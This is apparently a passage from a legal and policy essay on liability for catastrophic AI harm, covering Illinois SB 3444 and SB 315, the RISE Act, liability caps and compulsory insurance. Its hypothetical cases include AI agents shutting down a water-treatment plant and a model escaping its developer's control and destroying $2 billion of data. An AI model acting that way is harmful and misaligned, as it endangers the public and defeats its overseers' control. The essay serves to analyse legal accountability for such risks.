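Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer would owe nothing for critical harm if it did not "intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but could stop following it afterward. The report, published at release, summarizes the results of the developer's risk assessments. The protocol has to describe how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms, which results would make it act, how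 it reduces the risks and how it guards the model against theft. The text sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer that promised very little testing and did it would comply. The developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by complying with another state's similar framework. Or it could sign an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate them and let it release information about those already on the market. The federal route does not require the agency's approval, so a developer could qualify even if its model did badly in the evaluation,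 although the result would then be evidence of what the developer knew.

These routes are also carelessly drafted. A developer that uses the European or federal route counts as having complied with "subsection (a)", which contains the recklessness exception as well as the publication conditions. Read literally, this might protect even a reckless developer, a reading that one clearer sentence could have ruled out. A court would probably reject it anyway, because an agreement signed before a disaster can't establish how the developer behaved.

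#### A cap of zero

Under a shipowner's liability cap, victims still share a fund. SB 3444 would set the cap at zero, so victims would get nothing from the developer unless the recklessness exception applied.

Under the bill, a negligent developer whose AI agent destroyed $900 million of property would owe $900 million, but if the damage reached $1 billion, it would owe nothing. Near that threshold, the developer would try to show in court that the harm was larger than the victims claimed. The bill doesn't say that the 100 casualties must come from a single incident, so a developer might also try to add separate accidents together to reach the threshold.

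A zero cap also weakens the incentive to take care. If victims again have a 1 per cent chance of breaking the cap, the developer with $200 billion of assets that could cause a $1 trillion disaster would expect to pay $2 billion after the disaster, down from $11.9 billion with a $10 billion cap. Halving a 1 per cent risk of disaster would then reduce expected harm by $5 billion but save the developer only $10 million in expected payments. It would pay $500 million for that precaution only if victims had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving recklessness.

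Almost everything therefore depends on the exception, yet the bill neither defines "recklessly" nor assigns the burden of proof. Victims could argue that the developer must prove it was not reckless, because the bill makes this a condition of the protection the developer is seeking. The developer could reply that recklessness is a serious accusation and that the accuser should prove it, as under Article 4. A developer would fight hard over this point because a great deal of money could depend on it, as it did for the *Dali*'s owner and manager.

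#### Support, criticism and a rival bill

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 carries some weight because the bill would have protected it as much as OpenAI, though Anthropic also competes partly on its reputation for safety.

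Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. That is true under strict liability, which American courts might not apply to AI. But SB 3444 is very lenient even compared with negligence, because it would excuse gross carelessness as long as nobody was aware of the risk. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

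Illinois soon enacted stronger requirements without giving developers any protection in return. The Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May 2026, sent the bill back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The day before, senators had passed SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits but does not limit their liability. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and lists Cunningham among the co-sponsors. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

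SB 3444 might still return. The Senate had also sent SB 315 back to Assignments, in April 2025, and revived it 13 months later.

### The RISE Act

The federal bill is narrower. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would first have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about the product's known limitations.

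The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect only conduct that does not amount to "recklessness or willful misconduct", and it defines neither term. Its exception is still somewhat easier to apply than the one in SB 3444, because a court would ask whether the developer's act or omission was reckless, not whether the developer recklessly caused the critical harm. Under SB 3444, victims would also have to connect the recklessness to a disaster of that size.

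In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis denied that her bill would create "blanket immunity". Her denial is fair, because an injured patient could still sue the doctor, whereas victims of a terrorist attack under SB 3444 might have nobody worth suing. Lummis's bill would also rarely apply to a catastrophe, because terrorists do not have clients and an AI agent acting alone is not a professional's tool. The closest case might be a single error that reached thousands of patients through their doctors.

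Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office, tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), he worries that a company could keep its instructions secret by giving up the protection. Any law that offers protection in exchange for openness has this weakness, since the companies with the most to hide may prefer to risk lawsuits. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee.

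### What "reckless" means in Illinois

An Illinois court applying SB 3444 could borrow the definition of recklessness from the state's criminal code. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Recklessness*, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a result will follow, and doing so is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. The court would not have to use this definition, because SB 3444 is about civil claims. But the bill defines critical harm partly by reference to crimes of recklessness, which is a good reason to give the word the same meaning throughout.

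The Illinois definition and Article 4 both depend on what someone was actually aware of, but they differ in how likely that person must have thought the harm was. Under the Illinois definition, awareness of a substantial risk is enough, and that risk may be well below 50 per cent. Article 4 requires knowledge that the loss would probably result.

Carelessness without awareness of the risk meets neither test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Negligence* covers a person who "fails to be aware" of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, however obvious it was. The code defines knowledge more strictly than Article 4 does. According to the 2010 text on Justia, a legal website, someone acts with knowledge of a result only if they are aware that it is "practically certain". If Illinois legislators copied Article 4 without defining "knowledge", the test might be even harder to meet than the shipping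 one.

### Five decisions

In each case below, a developer has published everything SB 3444 requires and then makes a decision that is followed by a disaster large enough to count as critical harm. We assume that an Illinois court uses the criminal definition of recklessness, and we compare the result with the result under a cap that has Article 4's wording.

#### Releasing a model despite a 5 per cent risk

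The safety team tells the chief executive that there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will use a new model to make a biological weapon and kill thousands of people. The chief executive believes the estimate but releases the model anyway, to beat a competitor. A group then makes the weapon and uses it.

The developer loses the cap's protection under the Illinois definition of recklessness. The chief executive was aware of the risk, and a 1 in 20 chance of thousands of deaths is surely substantial. Getting ahead of a competitor does not justify that risk, and a reasonable person would have waited.

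The chief executive made the decision, so it counts as the company's own under Article 4, and it was reckless. But the chief executive thought there was a 95 per cent chance that nothing would happen. Nobody knew that the deaths would probably result, so the cap still applies.

#### Missing a warning from staff

An engineer concludes that a model will probably help someone carry out such an attack. The engineer's manager reads the warning, agrees with it and does nothing, because a delay would cost the team its bonus. No executive hears about the warning before the attack.

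Here somebody at the company did know that the loss was probable, but the cap holds because under Article 4 neither the engineer nor the manager is senior enough for that knowledge to count. SB 3444 refers only to what "the developer" did and does not specify whose state of mind matters. The developer would keep its protection if a court counted only the executives' state of mind, but lose it if the court also counted the manager's.

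#### Expecting a different disaster

Suppose a chief executive knows that a model's agents will probably commit billions of dollars of fraud on their own, and releases them to meet a sales target. The agents commit no fraud, but they shut down a water-treatment plant, and 200 people die. Nobody at the company had considered that this could happen.

The chief executive was reckless and knew that a financial loss would probably result, but the cap still holds. Article 4 requires knowledge of "such loss", and even on Baker's wider reading, deaths from bad water are not the type of loss the chief executive expected.

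The result in Illinois is uncertain. The criminal definition concerns the risk of whatever result the statute describes, and SB 3444 puts 100 casualties and $1 billion of property damage into one category, critical harm. Victims could argue that the chief executive disregarded a risk of critical harm and that critical harm occurred. The developer could reply that "the critical harms" must mean the deaths. If the chief executive had expected only $50 million of fraud, the victims' argument would fail, because fraud on that scale is not critical harm.

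#### Removing a safeguard

In a hypothetical case, a filter stops a model from helping with chemical weapons. The company's logs show that one group has asked for such help every day for a month, and the security team has learned that the group already has the ingredients. The team tells the chief executive that the group will probably carry out an attack if the filter is removed. The chief executive removes it because it slows the service for paying customers, and the group kills 150 people.

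This conduct meets both tests. The chief executive personally made the decision, knew that deaths of this kind would probably follow and had no good reason to take the risk. Only the recklessness exception removes the developer's protection here, because the publication conditions in SB 3444 don't require a developer to follow its protocol after release.

A developer would rarely have such clear information about one group. Suppose instead that the filter blocks 1,000 dangerous requests a month from people the company cannot identify, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a deadly attack if let through. Without the filter, the chance of at least one attack within a month is about 63 per cent. In the missing computer chips case, the Singapore judges refused to infer from the warehouse's overall losses that managers knew one particular package would go missing. The developer's position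 is worse, because its single decision to remove the filter made an attack probable. But victims would still have to prove that the chief executive had understood the combined risk, and each request on its own looks almost harmless.

#### Cancelling a test

Staff propose a two-week test of whether a model could copy itself out of the company's control. The chief executive suspects it could and cancels the test because a bad result would delay the release. The model escapes and destroys $2 billion of other companies' data.

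If the chief executive thought the risk was substantial, cancelling the test and releasing the model was a conscious disregard of that risk, and the developer loses its protection in Illinois. If the danger had never occurred to anyone, the company would be negligent at most and would keep that protection. Under Article 4 the cap probably holds in either case, because breaking it requires knowing that the harm will probably happen, and the chief executive at most suspected that it might.

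| Decision | Did the executives consciously disregard a substantial, unjustifiable risk? | Protection under SB 3444 | Did they know such loss would probably result? | Cap under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 5 per cent risk | Yes | Lost | No | Holds |
| Warning that stops at a manager | No, but the manager did | Unclear | No, but the manager did | Holds |
| Different disaster | Yes, but of fraud | Unclear | No, they expected fraud | Holds |
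| Safeguard removed | Yes | Lost | Yes | Broken |
| Test cancelled | Yes, if they suspected the danger | Lost | Probably not | Probably holds |

These results assume that victims can prove what the executives thought. But the executives would have a strong incentive to say they had doubted the estimate or misunderstood the warning.

### Small chances of enormous harm

The word "probably" produces the worst result in the first case. Under Article 4, a developer that knows of a 60 per cent chance that its model will cause an accident that kills one person would lose its cap, but a developer that knows of a 5 per cent chance that its model will kill 10,000 people would keep it. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for the first developer and 500 for the second.

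If fourteen releases each carried an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, at least one disaster would be slightly more likely than not. But a court might refuse to assess the releases together, as it might refuse to do with a dangerous captain's voyages.

Few people would release a model they thought would probably cause a catastrophe, since they would expect to lose the company too. It is easier to imagine people knowingly accepting a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large profit. A conduct test most needs to deter these people, but Article 4 leaves their liability capped.

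This was less of a problem in air law, where the wording began. The Singapore Court of Appeal quotes the British delegation to the 1955 conference, which wanted unlimited liability only where there was "an element of criminal intent". The delegation reasoned that, in return for the cap, passengers and cargo owners could recover up to that amount without proving negligence. The Singapore judges added that a cargo owner who wanted more could declare the true value of the goods and pay extra. Under SB 3444, victims of an AI catastrophe would have no guaranteed sum, and most could not have paid for better protection beforehand because they would never have dealt with the developer.

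The Illinois definition handles small chances better, but it doesn't specify whether the size of the harm alone can make a risk "substantial". A 5 per cent chance of mass death is an easy case, but a 0.5 per cent chance is harder. A court that looked only at the odds might dismiss one chance in 200. A court that also considered the harm would see that a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster amounts to $5 billion of expected harm, and that a developer which ignored a cheap way to reduce it had behaved very badly. Legislators could settle the point by stating that a small chance of catastrophe may be a substantial risk.

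Developers could reasonably object to this, because nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster accurately. Two competent teams might put the same risk at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent. After a disaster, a jury would see the higher figure in an internal report and might conclude that the company had knowingly risked people's lives. A developer that estimated its risks honestly would then be more exposed to liability than a competitor that took the same risks and wrote nothing down. A standard of "probably" at least gives developers a clear line that few would cross by accident.

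But the line is in the wrong place, because a rich developer certain to lose its cap for a breach would meet a far stricter standard. The rest of the Illinois definition also gives an honest developer some protection. The risk must be unjustifiable, and disregarding it must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. A developer would have a strong defence if it estimated a 5 per cent risk, added safeguards until its own staff and an outside reviewer put the risk far lower, and only then released the model. Its original estimate would help show that it had taken the danger seriously.

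### Reasons not to look

The "probably" threshold strengthens a developer's incentive not to run tests. Suppose executives believe there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a 60 per cent chance that the flaw, if present, will lead to disaster. Without a test, they know of a 12 per cent chance of disaster, and they can release the model and keep an Article 4 cap. If they run the test and find the flaw, they know of a 60 per cent chance, and they could lose the cap by releasing the same model.

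Cancelling the test works less well under the Illinois definition, because a 12 per cent chance of disaster is probably substantial already. Executives who cancelled it would have consciously disregarded that risk. They could protect themselves only by never forming the suspicion, for example by hiring few safety researchers or discouraging staff from putting worries in writing. A court would find that ignorance much harder to punish, since the executives could truthfully say that the danger had never occurred to them.

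The RISE Act would create a similar incentive. A developer can lose the Act's protection if it doesn't update its documents within 30 days after it "discovers" a new and material failure, and the missed update causes harm. The deadline never starts for a flaw that the developer doesn't look for.

#### Blind-eye knowledge

Courts in other fields have treated a deliberate refusal to look as a form of knowledge. The House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001) concerned a 1990 engine-room fire on a ship called the *Star Sea*. The crew waited about two and a half hours before releasing carbon dioxide to put out the fire, and it kept burning. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to an incompetent captain and to defective dampers that had contributed to the loss.

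The judges accepted that blind-eye knowledge could defeat the claim but found none. Lord Clyde said such knowledge requires at least a suspicion of a truth that the person does not want to know and refuses to investigate. Nobody whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem. The case summary *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes a similar definition from Lord Scott, whose example was Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there.

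The chief executive who cancelled the escape test suspected a particular danger and decided not to check, which fits this definition quite well. If a court applied the doctrine to Article 4, it could treat the chief executive as knowing that the model could escape. Victims would still have to show that someone who knew this would also have known that serious damage would probably follow.

But it is doubtful whether the doctrine applies to Article 4. The court in *Star Sea* was interpreting a section of the Marine Insurance Act about owners who are privy to sending an unseaworthy ship to sea, and the judges in *Nugent* did not accept blind-eye knowledge as actual knowledge under the air treaty. A legislature that wanted the doctrine to apply to AI developers should write it into the law. It should also decide how strong the suspicion must be. Anyone who runs an AI company will have read many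 general warnings about catastrophe, and the vague worry they raise should not count as knowledge of a particular flaw.

#### Requiring developers to look

A law can also take away the developer's choice. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to follow a published safety framework and undergo annual audits begin a year later. Most of the law's duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

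The new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would change two of the five cases. The company must give staff responsible for serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The engineer's warning could therefore reach them, although a model might cause a disaster before the next quarterly report. If the engineer told only the manager, the law would not require the manager to pass the warning on. A director who read the report and sincerely disbelieved it would still lack the knowledge that Article 4 requires.

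The law would help less with the cancelled test. A large developer must describe how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and must publish summaries of its assessments, but the law does not specify which tests to run. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the law, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework completely and still release something risky. If the framework never mentioned the escape test, the developer might not violate it by cancelling the test.

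Auditors could follow a list of required tests, but someone would first have to write it. TechNet, an industry group, objected that SB 315 already asks private auditors for highly subjective judgments without national standards. TechNet's members would have to pay for the audits, but its complaint is sensible, because a weak auditor might approve nearly anything and the developer could then use the approval as evidence that it had not been reckless. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

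The penalties are also small. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In an earlier example, delaying for testing cost a developer an expected $15 billion. An executive would not accept such a delay to avoid a $3 million penalty.

The records that SB 315 requires may matter more. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The law exempts the unredacted report from public-records requests and gives victims no new right to sue. But it leaves their existing rights unchanged, so they could ask a court to order disclosure during an ordinary negligence claim. The published summary might also give them a definite reason to think that useful documents exist, which the *Solong*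 claimants lacked.

If a legislature combined these duties with a liability cap, it could also remove the cap for a serious breach of them, as the Oil Pollution Act does with federal safety rules. Victims could then break the cap by showing that the developer skipped a required test. But this would not solve the problem of small chances. A developer could run every required test, accurately report a 5 per cent risk to its auditor, release the model and still keep an Article 4 cap.

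### When a user misuses the model

In three of the five cases, someone other than the developer carries out the attack. The developer could then argue that its recklessness, however bad, did not cause the harm.

The wording of SB 3444 would help the developer. The bill protects developers from claims for harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but removes the protection only if the developer recklessly "cause[d]" the harm. A developer could argue that its model had merely enabled the terrorists, who caused the deaths. On that reading, the protection would cover weapons attacks, but the exception would hardly ever apply to them. Victims could reply that harm can have several causes, and that supplying a dangerous tool to someone likely to misuse it is one of them. This is the better reading, since weapons attacks come first in the bill's definition of critical harm and nothing in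 the bill suggests that the exception leaves them out. But repeating "materially enabled" in the exception would have avoided the dispute.

Article 4 requires that the loss "resulted from" the owner's act or omission. This wording fits an attack by a third party more easily, but victims would still need evidence that the model made the difference. Suppose that a group would have had a 10 per cent chance of making a working weapon without the model and had a 40 per cent chance with it. If the group succeeds, there is a 75 per cent chance that it would have failed without the model, so victims can prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the group's chance without the model was already 30 per cent, that figure falls to 25 per cent and the victims lose, even though the model made the attack more likely. (This assumes that the model never hindered an attack that would otherwise have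 succeeded.)

SB 315 uses a different standard. It defines catastrophic risk to include a danger that a model will "materially contribute" to mass harm, and excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere. This definition is for regulation and does not decide who pays damages. If a liability law borrowed it, a court might hold the developer responsible in the second example too, provided that raising the chance of success from 30 to 40 per cent counted as a material contribution. The developer would probably argue that it should pay for only a quarter of the harm, because its model added 10 of the 40 percentage points of risk.

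Proving the effect of an omission is usually harder, because victims must show what would have happened if the company had acted. For the cancelled test, they would have to prove that it would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have delayed the release or fixed the model. Unlike the *Atlantik Confidence*, which nobody could inspect in deep water, an AI model may still be available to examine. If the developer has kept a copy, the victims' experts can ask the court for access and run the missing test themselves. A bad result would show how much the chief executive could have learned from two weeks of testing, but not what they knew before the disaster.

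## What compulsory insurance can and cannot do

A recklessness exception takes effect only after a disaster, and much then depends on what victims can prove about the executives' thoughts. If the law required every frontier developer to insure against catastrophe, and insurers charged more for dangerous models, a developer would pay each year for the risk it was creating, before any disaster and even if nobody could prove it was reckless. But insurers would have to be able to tell how dangerous each developer was, and they would cover only part of the worst harms.

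### How required cover changes incentives

Suppose a developer must carry insurance up to a limit L. If the insurer can observe the developer's care, a premium that just covers expected claims is p(x)L. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same whatever the developer does. Either way, the developer also pays for harm above the limit until its own assets run out.

The table shows what a precaution is worth to a developer if it halves a 1 per cent chance of an accident. The policy limit is $20 billion, and there is no liability cap.

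| Developer's assets | Harm | No insurance | Insured, care observed | Insured, care not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $5 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | $5 million | $105 million | $5 million |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |

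Compulsory insurance has the largest effect on the poorer developer, whose incentive to take the precaution grows about twentyfold if the insurer can observe its care. It raises the richer developer's incentive to prevent the $1 trillion disaster by only a tenth. Moral hazard is worst for the $20 billion accident, because the policy then covers the whole loss.

A liability cap set at the policy limit would change the last row. The richer developer would face no uninsured loss, so halving the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would save it only $100 million in premiums, or nothing if the insurer could not observe its precautions. The developer would therefore not buy the $500 million precaution from the earlier example.

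Trout reviews several ways insurers can reduce moral hazard. They can make the policyholder pay the first part of any claim, inspect its operations, or require particular precautions as a condition of cover. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password at login. Insurers can also refuse to sell a policy. Where cover is compulsory, a refusal would stop the developer from operating, so the insurer would have some of the power of a licensing agency.

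The evidence on whether insurance reduces accidents overall is mixed. Trout cites one study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, and another that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Insurance seems to have reduced severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased minor, frequent pollution. One likely reason is that insurers inspect more thoroughly when they could lose a great deal on a single policy.

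### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined compulsory insurance with a liability cap for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for large reactors, plus a surcharge.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
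| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The total of the two layers is also the cap on liability. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the first layer must equal the most cover that private insurers offer "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", so the cap rises when insurers offer more. Congress also linked the second layer to inflation. Shipping's caps had no such link, and inflation reduced their real value for years at a time.

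American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the first layer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the $500 million limit, which American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes as a lifetime limit for each site. The pool sends engineers to inspect the plants and charges more for those it considers riskier.

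Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take seven annual payments, although the regulator can ask Congress to advance the money. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount for it as other owners pay for each of theirs, about 1 per cent of the layer. This shared liability gives owners a good reason to watch one another, but it adds little to any one owner's incentive to run its own plant safely.

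#### How the Act treats recklessness

The cap on compensation is the same whether a nuclear operator was careful or reckless. After the most serious releases of radiation, operators must also waive the defence that they were not at fault, so victims don't have to prove what anyone knew.

A reckless operator may still have to pay punitive damages. In *In re TMI* (1995), reported in Environmental Law Reporter, a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs could seek them from the operators of the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, the plaintiffs alleged that the operators had recklessly ignored information about faulty equipment and falsified leak tests.

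Congress restricted punitive damages in 1988. Guttman (2002) explains in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* that courts interpreted the restriction as still allowing them where the federal government would not have to pay. Contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites had more protection, because the government generally paid for the harm they caused, no matter how culpable they were. But the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties if they break the rules "knowingly and willfully".

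For power plants, the law keeps compensation separate from punishment, much as compulsory motor insurance does in Britain. Victims can collect from the insured fund without proving recklessness, and the insurer must still pay if they do prove it.

#### How well the system has worked

No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. Three Mile Island produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million for them, including legal costs. Adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. These quick payments support the claim that compulsory insurance can pay victims faster than ordinary litigation.

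The second layer has never had a real test. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan reportedly caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Guttman worried in 2002 that a design flaw could shut many reactors at once and leave their owner without the income to pay its share. An owner of 20 reactors would now owe up to $494 million a year.

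The nuclear industry's safety record is weak evidence that insurance prevents accidents. Nuclear plants also have strict regulators, and an owner that causes a meltdown loses an expensive reactor whatever its insurer does.

### Trout's plan for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A developer's liability would be strict, limited and exclusive, and the developer would have to insure it.

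Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, so its suppliers and customers wouldn't each have to insure against the same disaster. A developer also couldn't escape liability by letting a poorly funded customer run its riskiest applications. But a customer who used a model carelessly would owe the victims nothing. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous.

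Trout accepts that a cap might seem to create moral hazard, but points out that a company's assets already limit what it pays. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, and suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would lead them to scale back their activity rather than take more care. With a $200 billion cap, a developer with $200 billion in assets would have as much to lose as without one, but the argument does not support a $10 billion cap for the same company.

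A regulator may find it much harder to establish whether a model contributed to an attack than to measure a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Trout suggests defining the covered events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Each new condition would give an insurer another reason to dispute a claim.

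#### The conditions for insurance to reduce harm

In a December 2025 paper, Trout set out more carefully when insurance is likely to prevent accidents. By then he worked for an AI insurance company and so had an interest in the spread of such insurance, but he still argued that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little.

Trout's example of a bad design would require many companies to insure against a wide range of AI harms, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for this business, set rough prices and wait for claims to reveal the true risk. They could not wait if one claim might cost them billions. Trout therefore prefers to require only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for a few named catastrophes. Under his proposal, insurers could not exclude chemical or biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure.

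He would also bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the firm that owns them. A captive has little reason to challenge its owner's optimism or slow a release.

Trout expects the best results from a single specialised insurer. If several insurers compete, one that pays for safety research may lose customers to rivals that use the results and charge less. The developers could own the insurer as a mutual, like shipowners' P&I clubs, and lend it engineers who understand the models. If they failed to agree on a mutual, the government could make ordinary insurers form a pool.

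An insurer that covered the whole industry would work better under strict liability than under negligence. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so the insurer could reduce negligence claims by keeping everyone's standards low, and might avoid research that would raise them. Under strict liability, it could reduce claims only by preventing harm or disputing what caused it.

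A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. If five developers had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million under the nuclear scheme. The richest could pay, but a disaster might damage the whole industry just when its members owed the money. The leading developers could also use the mutual to overcharge a new competitor or refuse to insure it. Trout's earlier paper suggests regulating premiums, which would address overcharging but not refusal to insure.

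#### How much cover insurers could provide

Trout estimates from the largest existing policies that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The largest policies for airlines and nuclear operators seem to have limits in the low billions, and some companies hold several. Property and casualty insurers in the United States have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in total, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

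The $20 billion figure comes from familiar risks, and insurers would offer much less for AI. After talking to some of them, Trout expects a developer could buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. That is roughly 30 to 45 times the rate a one-reactor nuclear site pays. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million unless the government intervenes or developers form a mutual insurer.

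Even with a required minimum of $2 billion in coverage, halving a 1 per cent risk of disaster would reduce a fair premium by only $10 million. If compulsory insurance made a rich developer much more careful, the main cause would have to be the insurer's inspections and power to refuse cover.

### What insurers offer now

Most of the insurance that developers can buy covers ordinary business claims for professional errors, injuries, property damage and some cyberattacks. Trout reported in late 2025 that few of these policies mentioned AI harms, but that brokers expected the policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false answers and copyright infringement. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous.

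Insurers have begun to clarify whether general liability policies cover AI. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in these policies. If many insurers adopt the exclusions, developers and their customers will have to buy AI cover separately or go without it.

Existing policies leave out most catastrophes. They almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* reported in January 2026 that the market could not provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes. Anthropic's prospectus gave investors a similar warning later that year.

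Large companies often use captives, which are insurers they own, and Trout expects Google and Microsoft to meet any loosely worded requirement that way. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it does not put an outsider's money at risk.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Even if insurers offered enough cover, they might not make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base this objection on cyber insurance, which insurers have sold for more than two decades. Most victims of cyberattacks did not have to report them, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

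Insurers also struggled to tell how careful companies were. They usually relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Competition discouraged closer inspection, because customers could move to an insurer that asked fewer questions. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

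After a cyberattack, the lawyers whom insurers hired sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because victims might use the records in court. This reduced the insurer's liability, but the insurer also lost information that could have prevented the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff would therefore put reporting requirements before greater liability for AI companies.

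Trout replies that insurers can require good practices even when they cannot price each company's risk accurately. He adds that a premium based on revenue still makes a company pay more as it does more, which could slow a reckless race to release models. He also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable, and attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. But the pandemic can't explain the ransomware claims of 2019. And an insurer can profit by charging every company the average price, without making any of them safer.

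His nuclear evidence is more relevant. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This suggests that insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger well with little data, although they may have charged extra simply because they were uncertain.

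Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having a few large policyholders, so an insurer could afford to inspect each one closely instead of sending a questionnaire. But as in cybersecurity, the technology changes quickly and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Of the two problems Schwarcz and Wolff describe, a specialised insurer could fix superficial inspections more easily than the lack of knowledge about what works, because an engineer with full access to a model still needs to know what to look for.

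### Why insurance needs real liability

An insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, which may total far less than the harm its customer causes. In their response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which concerned frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that even when insurance is compulsory, premiums will not track risk if companies escape liability, for example through legal protections for developers or weak enforcement.

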